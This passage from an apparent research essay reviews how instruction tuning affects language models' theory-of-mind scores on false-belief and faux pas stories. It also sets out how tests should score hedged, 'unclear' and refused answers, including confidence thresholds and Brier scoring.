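A model can't hedge on this test, because it doesn't write anything and "unclear" isn't one of the endings. The method is therefore good at measuring what a model can work out, but not whether it would say so. If tuning only makes a model reluctant to commit, the base and tuned versions should score about the same. A lower score for the tuned version would suggest that tuning had damaged the inference. A higher score would suggest that tuning had improved the inference or made it easier to draw out.

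An ending can also be likely for reasons unrelated to belief. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. The versions in which the character sees the move help detect this, since a model that always chose the kitchen would get them wrong.

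The format of the prompt is harder to deal with. An unfinished sentence suits a base model, and a question suits a tuned one, especially in the fixed chat layout it was trained on. Either model can do badly in the other's format even if it has the knowledge being tested.

This may already have misled people about GPT-3. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues found that a tuned version of GPT-3 did poorly on Sally-Anne stories, which contradicted earlier results by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. They thought the difference in format probably explained the conflicting results, since they had asked open questions and Kosinski had used unfinished sentences.

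### The view that tuning improves social reasoning

Van Duijn and colleagues give the best-known argument that tuning helps. In late spring 2023 they compared four base models and seven tuned ones with 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two Dutch schools. The tests were the Sally-Anne story, a harder version about what one character thinks another believes, the Strange Stories test, and a set of true-or-false questions about who thinks what about whom. Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level. Several of the larger tuned models did, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest.

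Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that tuning may strengthen a model's ability to coordinate with another perspective, which theory-of-mind tests draw on. They draw an analogy with people, whose communication depends on a willingness to coordinate with someone else's point of view. Children get rewarded for this as they grow up, and people who don't do it risk being left out. Tuning similarly rewards a model for helpful answers and penalises unhelpful ones, and a helpful answer has to take account of what the other person wants to know.

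They also suggest, more modestly, that base models already have most of the knowledge and that tuning teaches them to apply it appropriately. On this account too, the unseen knowledge is in the base model.

The comparison is weak evidence for either version, because most of the base and tuned models differed in much more than tuning. GPT-4 was probably far larger than any of the base models. The study included both versions of Falcon, a small open model, and the result was reversed on the harder Sally-Anne story, where the tuned version failed every question and the base version didn't. The children's scores on the Sally-Anne stories were also easy to beat, partly because the children had to type and explain their answers.

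The researchers tried to be fair to the base models by giving them unfinished sentences instead of questions, and by supplying the correct answer to the previous question before asking why a character would do something. The children and the tuned models had to explain whatever answer they had given. The base models still did badly, but the researchers thought the format might have hidden some of the models' knowledge.

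The faux pas result also counts against the cooperation argument. A cooperative listener takes "Did Lisa know?" as a request for a best guess, so tuning should make "unclear" less common. Yet GPT-4, the best model in this study, gave that answer about the curtains in the same spring. The argument can still hold if the people rewarding GPT-4 considered unsupported guesses unhelpful, but then we can no longer use it to predict whether tuning will make a model guess more or less often.

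### Many models, the same stories

Newer studies make fairer comparisons because they use open models that exist in both base and tuned versions. Three studies from 2026 used the same 192 passages, which are 16 variants of each of 12 stories like the one about David's wine. The variants differ in whether the character sees the move, how the last sentence is worded, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last.

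Trott and colleagues found that the 41 models got 56.4% of the passages right on average, not much better than guessing, while people got 82.7%. The tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored highest, at about 74.5%, and its base version was also among the best performers.

The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. But the base group includes the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions and were trained on much less text. When the researchers controlled for model size and the amount of training text, tuning did not significantly predict accuracy. Only size did, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 8 percentage points.

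The unfinished sentences might have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested them with a question in their own chat format. The average rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain, and the best models didn't improve at all. The original format therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the tuned models' scores much. This gives some support to the claim that tuning makes little difference, though many of the models were so close to guessing that they had little knowledge for a better format to reveal.

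In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested the cooperation idea that two of them helped propose in 2023. They compared 17 open models, a mix of base, instruction-following and reasoning versions. Overall, the instruction-following versions did better than the base models by an estimated 0.33 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 58%.

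The gain depended on the wording of the passages. Half end with a phrase such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and half describe an action, such as going to get the wine. The table shows how often the base versions of OLMo 2 were right.

| Did the character see the move? | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| No | "Thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
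| Yes | Action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Yes | "Thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model is right 94% of the time when the character missed the move, but only 19% of the time when the character saw it, because it still tends to choose the old location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when it may not be, and "Alex knows" when it is. Trott and colleagues found that people reading the passages show the same tendency.

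A researcher who tested this base model only on the stories where the character missed the move would conclude that it understood false beliefs almost perfectly. The original faux pas stories could mislead researchers in the same way, because the speaker is always ignorant. A base model could give "didn't know" a high probability on all of them just because it associates certain words with that answer. If tuning removed that association, the tuned version might say "unclear", and the difference would look exactly like hidden knowledge.

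Tuning helped most on the passages where base models did worst, which left out the word "thinks" and had a character who hadn't seen the move. But the reasoning versions did worse than the base models on those passages, and post-training made the largest OLMo 2 model worse when the character had seen the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a cooperative effect is mixed.

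*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) follows OLMo 2 through its training. OLMo 2's developers publish the model after instruction tuning and again after preference training, so the effects of the two stages can be separated. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the "thinks" passages barely changed at any stage of post-training. On the passages that describe an action, accuracy improved markedly when the character had missed the move. If preference training damaged the model's grasp of other people's beliefs, it should have reversed some of this improvement, but Rivière and colleagues report no such reversal.

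They also found gaps in what the base model knew about the story. It could usually report where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it, but it couldn't reliably name the character who had originally put it in its starting place. When the last sentence was about what Marta thinks, the model tended to say the wine was in the garage, although Marta had moved it to the fridge herself. So a base model can be right about David's false belief without having a consistent picture of what happened.

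### An ability that tuning brings out

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report a much larger difference between base and tuned models. One test asks what one person thinks another person believes. Ben thinks a cup is blue, and Anna knows it is red. The model has to complete the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The correct answer is blue, and guessing between the two colours would be right half the time.

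The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model with 7 billion parameters, was right 9% of the time, compared with 94% for the tuned version. The base model scored far below chance because it nearly always gave the cup's true colour rather than guessing. Every base model the researchers tested this way failed, including one with 32 billion parameters.

Worked examples did little to help the base models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 11% and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 37%. But when the prompt broke the problem into two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks about it, the models scored 99% and 100%. The prompt didn't state a rule for choosing the answer.

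The base models solved the problem only when the prompt laid out the steps, while the tuned model solved it without that help. If tuning hid social knowledge, we would expect the base models to answer correctly and the tuned model to fail. The two-step prompt didn't change the base models' weights, so the ability must have been there before tuning, or at least the parts of it that the prompt helped the models combine.

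The jump from 9% to 94% calls for caution, partly because Steele and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The tuned model's second-order accuracy was also near perfect only in its chat format, and close to chance when it had to complete a plain sentence. Much of the difference may therefore come from tuning and format together, so it is a poor measure of how much tuning alone adds. Breaking a problem into steps is also part of solving it, so success with the prompt doesn't show that the base model could have put the steps together itself.

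The ability wasn't equally robust in every tuned model. On a different kind of story, about a moved object, the tuned Qwen model still scored 97%. But a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 88% on the first kind to between 57% and 65%, and its answers mostly depended on the order in which the story mentioned the locations.

### Models that predict better than they play

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that tuned models were worse than base models at predicting a partner's moves. The models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. The researchers measured how often each model predicted the partner's move and how well it played.

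The models included base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, among them the 70-billion-parameter chat model that got nearly full marks on the faux pas test. A win is worth one point, a tie zero, and a loss minus one. The table shows how many points per round each model fell short of perfect play, so lower is better. Choosing at random would fall short by about 1 point per round.

| LLaMA-2 version | Partner's move predicted | Points lost per round |
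|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| 70B chat | 92.1% | 0.857 |
| 13B base | 96.7% | 1.015 |
| 13B chat | 93.7% | 0.891 |
| 7B base | 95.6% | 0.972 |
| 7B chat | 94.3% | 0.904 |

At every size, the chat version was worse than the base version at predicting moves but better at playing. Riemer and colleagues' explanation is that predicting the next move in a sequence is close to what a base model learns to do, and that tuning moves the model away from this and towards making decisions.

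The loss in prediction is small but clear, since the margins of error are less than half a percentage point. The improvement in play is less certain. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the margin of error is 0.142 for the chat version and 0.067 for the base version, so the two ranges overlap, and neither model played much better than chance. Both versions could predict their opponent's moves but mostly failed to use those predictions. If the base model had played the winning response to each of its own predictions, it would have lost only 0.048 points per round.

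This is the best evidence here that tuning can weaken a model's predictions about others, but we can infer little from it about knowledge of minds. After fifty rounds of "rock", a model can predict another "rock" just by continuing the pattern, without any idea of what the partner believes or what people consider rude.

In the same study, a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted the partner's move only 63.7% of the time, yet lost just 0.074 points per round, less than a simple program that counted past moves. If it had acted on its stated predictions, it would have lost 0.544 points per round. Its play therefore reflected something about the partner that its predictions didn't. This resembles the hyperconservatism hypothesis about GPT-4, in that the model's answer to a direct question understates what it can use. But the model played badly when the partner's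 moves depended on its own, and Riemer and colleagues have no explanation for the mismatch between its predictions and its play. They also didn't compare the model with its base version, so they can't say whether training caused the mismatch.

### Belief information inside the models

Accuracy is indirect evidence of what a model has inferred. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also test whether its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, contain information about a character's belief.

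Steele and colleagues copied activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and is about to answer "blue". The researchers copy in a small part of the activity from a run in which she believes it is red, and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer changes to "red", that part of the activity controls which colour the model gives.

The researchers found one component that holds the colour and another that determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the truth. In Qwen2.5-7B, both worked much the same way before and after tuning. In both versions, the component that controlled answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 92% of its full effect, and the activity that switched the model between belief and reality did so every time. They concluded that, for simple beliefs like Anna's, tuning changes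 what a model shows more than what it represents.

Steele and colleagues did find one difference between the base and tuned models. Sometimes the text states a character's belief outright, and sometimes the model has to infer it from what the character saw. In the base models, a component found using stated beliefs kept at least 74% of its effect on inferred ones. In the tuned Qwen model it kept only 47%, although a component found using inferred beliefs kept 89% of its effect on stated ones. They suggest that tuning added to the mechanism for inferring beliefs. A tuned OLMo 2 model didn't show the same imbalance, so this may be particular to Qwen.

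Other work suggests that tuning can improve models' internal representations of belief. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a study by Bortoletto and colleagues across several model families, which found that these representations became more accurate and reliable with model size and instruction tuning. Representations of what a character believed were more fragile than representations of what the reader knew, and could change with irrelevant details of the prompt. The textbook still calls the role of post-training in theory of mind largely unclear.

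None of these results shows that tuning erases information about beliefs, which is consistent with the hyperconservatism hypothesis. But a comparison with the base model can't show whether the tuned model had made the inference when it wrote "unclear". To show that, a researcher would have to examine the tuned model as it gives that answer and find internal activity that tracks whether the speaker knew and changes when the remark changes. This would be stronger evidence than any base model's score because it would come from the same model answering the same question.

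The results for false beliefs may also not carry over to faux pas. The wine story states that David was out when Marta moved the wine, but a model has to infer Lisa's ignorance from her remark. A base model might keep track of the wine perfectly and still give "she knew" and "she didn't know" about equal probability.

The direct test needs an open model whose base version is available and whose tuned version often gives "unclear" replies about the faux pas stories. This rules out GPT-4, which is closed, and LLaMA-2, whose chat model gave almost no "unclear" replies.

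## How should a test score hedges, non-answers and refusals?

Researchers have to decide how to score a model's reply when it is "it is unclear". Suppose a model answers the belief question for ten faux pas stories. For six of them it gives the right answer, that the speaker didn't know, and for the other four it answers that the story leaves the matter unclear.

| What the marker does with the four "unclear" answers | Calculation | Score |
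|---|---|---|
| Marks them wrong | 6 / 10 | 0.6 |
| Drops them | 6 / 6 | 1.0 |
| Gives half a point each | (6 + 2) / 10 | 0.8 |

People score about 0.9 on this test, so the marker's choice decides whether the model does worse or better than they do.

If the researchers made the model choose and it kept its six answers, it would get between six and ten right, an accuracy of 0.6 to 1.0. Only further questions can narrow that range. GPT-4 similarly scored about 60% and almost never answered that the speaker knew, so its range runs from about 60% to nearly 100%. The human score falls inside that range, so the original test alone can't show whether GPT-4 was worse than people at working out what the speaker knew.

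### Zero, nothing or half a point

If a test marks "unclear" as wrong, its score measures how often a model gives the right answer. This is useful, but the score doesn't distinguish a model that misread the story from one that declined to give a definite answer.

This kind of marking also rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a right answer scores one, and wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, then any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure should still answer. They argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, because developers tune models to do well on tests and most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

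The faux pas test, as Strachan and colleagues scored it, also penalizes models for not guessing. A developer who trained a model to do well on it would be training the model to answer "no" even when the evidence was evenly balanced. GPT-4 lost points because it didn't guess, so if OpenAI's other tests rewarded guessing, that wasn't enough to make it guess here.

If "unclear" answers are dropped, the score measures how often a model is right when it answers. A model can then get full marks by answering one easy question and declining the rest. On the original faux pas test, GPT-3.5 almost never committed to an answer and did well on only one story. Dropping its "unclear" answers would probably have given it a high score based mostly on that story.

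Researchers in other fields do drop non-answers, and they can lose a lot of data. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of how people form political opinions. They left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. In their main comparison with people, this rule removed 18 of the 40 model-study combinations, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They also found signs that the information in the prompt affected when models opted out. If models tend to opt out under particular conditions, the remaining answers are not a fair sample.

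Giving half a point to a response that doesn't choose an answer assumes that the model could only have guessed. With two possible answers, a random guess earns half a point on average. This score is therefore fair to a model that can't infer what the speaker knew, but too low for one that can infer it fairly well and still doesn't give an answer.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested that assumption on other material. The researchers took two-option questions that models had answered "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, the model in the example would get 2.64 of its four "unclear" stories right and score 0.86. GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question suggests that it would have done even better.

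The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't answer or because nobody could. In at least 94.6% of cases, the response was that nobody could have answered. GPT-4 similarly responded that the story didn't give enough information, and these results are a reason not to take such responses at face value.

### Credit for mentioning the right answer

A more generous marker could give the point to any reply that mentions the right possibility. Strachan and colleagues tried this because they worried that their strict marking had penalised the GPT models for being uncertain. A reply that the speaker might or might not have remembered, which originally scored zero, now scored one. The GPT models' scores rose only marginally.

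The scores barely rose because many of the non-committal replies said only that the story didn't make clear whether the speaker knew. These replies didn't offer the speaker's ignorance as a possible explanation, so they earned nothing under either rule. Only the less common replies that set out both possibilities gained a point.

GPT-4's score depended heavily on how the researchers treated uncertainty. Both of their scoring rules gave zero to "the story doesn't say", which was the usual reply. Dropping those replies, or giving them half a point, would have raised the score a great deal.

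A hedged answer such as "She probably didn't know" mentions the right possibility, so if the markers had been rejecting many answers like that, rescoring under the new rule would have raised the scores noticeably. It didn't, so either GPT-4 wrote few such answers or the markers had already accepted them.

Even where this rule makes a difference, it measures very little. Anyone who understands the question can see that Lisa either knew or didn't, so a model that lists both possibilities every time would get full marks without reading the story.

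The original all-four rule can't help a model that answers "unclear" either, because the belief question still counts. When Strachan and colleagues applied it, human scores fell, but GPT-4 still scored an estimated 27 percentage points below humans (95% range 13 to 60). GPT-3.5 scored 67 points below humans, and LLaMA2 scored 13 points above them. GPT-4's low score therefore doesn't depend on which of the test's questions count.

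### Stories in which the speaker did know

A model that always says "she didn't know" gets ten out of ten on the faux pas stories, whichever of these rules the marker applies to "unclear".

The remedy is to add ten stories in which the speaker did know, like the one where Amanda asks Michael about his poetry. Suppose the cautious model from the first example also gets six of these right and answers "unclear" on the other four. The table compares its results on all twenty stories with those of two models whose answers don't depend on the story.

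| Model | "Unclear" marked wrong | "Unclear" dropped | Half a point for "unclear" | Point for any mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 12 right and 8 "unclear" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Always "she didn't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "she may or may not have known" | 0 | No score | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The cautious model now beats the one that always says "she didn't know" under every rule, although its score under the last rule depends on how it words its "unclear" replies. A stricter test could use pairs of stories that differ only in the speaker's remark. A model would get a point only for answering both correctly, so the one that always says "she didn't know" would score zero.

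Some evidence suggests that models lean towards "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, every model gave more answers equivalent to "no" in the yes-or-no format, with increases of 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose the label equivalent to "no" for 1,265 of 3,394 questions, but answered "no" to 2,145 in the yes-or-no format.

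The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. When asked whether it *disagreed*, GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, but it should have said "no" 2,129 times to be consistent with its choice of labels. Braun also found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and the legal clauses in the test are very different from faux pas stories. Still, even a modest tendency to say "no" would raise a model's score on the original faux pas stories.

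### Telling the model to commit

Researchers can also avoid "unclear" answers by asking models not to give them. Holl-Etten and colleagues told GPT-4 to decide on the single most likely answer, and it scored 92%, compared with about 60% in the earlier study. But the two studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Strachan and colleagues | Holl-Etten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2023 | November 2023 |
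| Access to GPT-4 | ChatGPT website | OpenAI's programming interface |
| Stories | Ten from the child version | Nine from the adult version |
| Language | English | English and German |
| Instructions | The questions will be about what happened in the story | Give the single most likely answer, be brief, take the characters' perspective |
| What counts towards the score | The belief question | Six questions per story |
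| Uncertain answers | Only a commitment to "no" scores | A hedged answer can score, and markers count the hedges separately |

Any of these could explain part of the gap, and the published figures don't separate them. The 92% also didn't include any stories without a faux pas, although the adult test has ten.

The separate count of hedges is the most useful part of the method, because a single score would have hidden either the accuracy or the hedging. Two raters scored each answer for correctness, then noted whether it contained an uncertain word such as "maybe". Each run of the test had 54 answers. In English, GPT-4 averaged 49.6 correct answers and used an uncertain word in 19.4 of the 54 (36%). In German, it averaged 49.5 correct answers and used an uncertain word in 22.5 (42%).

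GPT-3.5 hedged less than GPT-4 and was right less often. In English, it got 45.2 answers right per run and hedged 16.1. If all the hedged answers had been marked right, scoring them zero instead would have cut GPT-4's lead from 4.4 answers per run to 1.1.

We can't tell from these totals how often GPT-4 hedged on the belief question. Only nine of the 54 answers in each run were about what the speaker knew, so more than half of the hedges in English must have come from other questions, such as how a character felt, where it is natural to write "She probably felt embarrassed". We also don't know how often people hedge on this test, though in an earlier study by the same group, they used uncertain words in only about 6% of their answers to a similar test.

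#### How a ban can distort a comparison

A ban on non-answers can also distort comparisons within a single study. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do better on false belief questions if they first work out which events a character knows about. They compared this method with a plain prompt and with a prompt to reason step by step. Unlike the plain prompt, the step-by-step prompt included an instruction always to pick an option and never to say there wasn't enough information.

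On one set of false belief questions, GPT-4 scored 25.5% with the plain prompt and 74.25% with the step-by-step one, while GPT-3.5's score fell from 67.25% to 34%. Since the prompts differed in both the reasoning and the ban, these results don't show how much each contributed to either change.

Wilf and colleagues put a similar ban in some of their prompts for the two smaller LLaMA2 chat models, which often declined to answer. They attributed the refusals to Meta's safety guardrails. The largest LLaMA2 model gave definite answers about faux pas, so how readily models answer can vary a good deal between models from the same company and with the type of question.

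They also point out that declining to answer can push a score below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. But a low score doesn't show that a model declined. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got only 2% of the simplest false belief questions in that set right, and in the researchers' experience, models given such prompts often say what is true instead of what the character believes. Readers would need a count of the non-answers to distinguish declining from wrong answers.

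A follow-up request puts gentler pressure on a model. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to name the emotion a character would feel in each of 58 stories. After each answer, they asked the model to be as precise as possible, and they scored only its second answer. The GPT-4 version got 38 right, close to the average of about 40 for typical adults. But the researchers don't mention making the same follow-up request to the human volunteers, or report how the models' first answers would have scored.

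Forbidding the answer "unclear" is a reasonable way to test what a model can do, as long as the researchers also ask the same questions without the ban. Otherwise they can't tell how often the model would have declined to answer, or distinguish its guesses from its inferences.

### Likelihoods and answer probabilities

Asking which of two things is more likely encourages a model to choose without forbidding other answers. This worked well with GPT-4, though not every time, so researchers still need a rule for scoring answers that pick neither side. In their later experiment, Strachan and colleagues coded "knew" as +1, "unsure" as 0 and "didn't know" as −1, and averaged the scores. The average shows which way the answers lean, but an average of zero could come from a model that is always unsure or from one that says "knew" half the time and "didn't know" the other half. They also published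 the counts of each answer, which distinguish these two cases.

A test could instead ask for a number, such as the probability that Lisa didn't know. The usual way to mark such answers is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if she didn't know and 0 if she did.

Suppose a model is 75% sure that Lisa didn't know, and that it is right to be exactly that sure. Its expected scores are:

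- if it says 75%: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875
- if it says 100%: 0.75 × 0² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.25
- if it says 50%: 0.5² = 0.25

The honest answer scores best, and bluffing is penalized exactly as much as not committing to an answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same idea in training, adding a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers because a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing. This is harder to apply to faux pas stories because the "truth" is the answer key. If the keyed answer is that Lisa didn't know, a model that gives that answer 100% will always beat one that gives it 90%, even if 90% is the more sensible reading of the story.

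With an open model, researchers can skip the written answer and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, as they do with base models. This can be misleading for a chat model. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of beginning its reply with "It is unclear", a 4% chance of "No" and a 1% chance of "Yes". If researchers count only "Yes" and "No", the share for "No" is 80%. That may be good evidence of which way the model leans, but a user would nearly always see a reply that begins "It is unclear".

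The order of the options also matters, because a model may prefer whichever comes first. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) presents the four options in its multiple-choice questions in four different orders and averages the results. For the likelihood question, asking both "knew or didn't know" and "didn't know or knew" would be enough.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence and its caution separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. It then estimated how the chance of abstaining depended on the model's confidence, controlling for question difficulty. This gives the model's threshold, the level of confidence at which it starts to answer. Two models could be equally sure that Lisa didn't know, but one might still say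 "unclear" because its threshold is higher.

### How sure should a model be before it answers?

A test scored only right or wrong doesn't specify how sure a respondent should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, such as 75%, and tells the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

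If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model should answer when the expected score of answering is more than zero, the score for "I don't know". Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t. So the model does best by answering when its confidence p is above the threshold t, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

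The next table applies this to the invented figures from earlier, in which a reader was 90% sure that Lisa didn't know about the curtains and 50% sure that Uncle Tom didn't know about the pie. It shows the expected score for answering "no".

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Lisa (90% sure) | Tom (50% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
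| 90% | 9 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 95% | 19 | −1.0 | −9.0 |

(The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the cost at 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3, the figure that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses.)

With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should say "no" about Lisa and "unclear" about Tom. With 95%, it should say "unclear" about both. Calling GPT-4 too cautious therefore assumes something about how sure it should have been before answering. The faux pas test's marking implied a threshold of zero, but nobody gave GPT-4 that threshold.

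The threshold can also change which model scores higher. The cautious model gives six right answers and four "unclear", while a bolder one answers all ten questions and gets eight right. With no penalty for wrong answers, the bolder model leads by 8 points to 6. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, they tie on 6. With a penalty of three points, the cautious model leads by 6 points to 2.

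Giving partial credit for "unclear" is the same scheme on a different scale. If we multiply every score by (1 − *t*) and then add *t*, a right answer is still worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 and "I don't know" is worth *t*. Giving half a point for "unclear" is therefore equivalent to telling a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

This assumes that models can judge their own confidence and will act on the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested open models with several wordings of such rules and gives reason to doubt that assumption. As its title suggests, a model that sometimes abstains isn't necessarily applying the threshold it was given. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by asking the same questions with different thresholds. A model that follows the rule should say "unclear" more often as the penalty for a mistake increases, starting with the stories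 where the evidence is weakest.

The scheme also has no category for hedged answers such as "probably not". Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", though they think it is better than using only right and wrong. This gap is serious for the faux pas test, because a hedged answer is often the best one.

### Choosing a score to suit the purpose

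The best general practice is to publish a count of each kind of answer: committed and right, hedged and right, non-committal, refused, and wrong. Readers can then calculate any of the scores above themselves. However, separate counts don't provide a single number for ranking models.

Scorers still have to decide which answers count as hedged. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks models physics questions about videos, has a workable rule. A reply that expresses doubt but still picks an answer, such as "it appears to go left", counts as an answer, while one that says the question can't be settled counts as an abstention. By this rule, "she probably didn't know" is an answer and "it is unclear" is an abstention. But *TRAPSBench* groups refusals with replies that there isn't enough information. A theory-of-mind test should keep them apart, since a refusal may reflect a company's policy more than the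 story.

The most important of these counts depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know whether a model *can* work out what Lisa knew, they should make it easy for the model to commit to an answer, either by asking which possibility is likelier or by reading the answer probabilities. They should also include as many stories in which the speaker knew as stories in which the speaker didn't. Marking "unclear" wrong is a poor choice for this purpose because it counts caution as inability.

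Researchers who want to know what a model *typically* does should ask the question as a user would, without banning hedges or adding a follow-up question, and report how often the model gives a definite answer as well as how often it is right. GPT-4's "unclear" about the curtains is then a finding, and a prompt that removed it would hide the behavior they want to measure.

Usefulness is harder to score because it depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend's insult was deliberate may lose the friend if the chatbot wrongly says that it was. A wrong "she knew" should therefore probably carry a heavier penalty than a wrong "she didn't know", but a scheme with a single penalty treats them the same. "She probably didn't know" would serve this user better than "it is unclear", and perhaps better than a flat "no". Holl-Etten and colleagues, who hope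 that chatbots can help autistic people interpret social situations, instead count GPT-4's frequent "maybes" as a drawback because they think these users need clear guidance. But they also say that nobody has yet asked the users, whose judgement would be the best guide to how heavily to penalise a "maybe".
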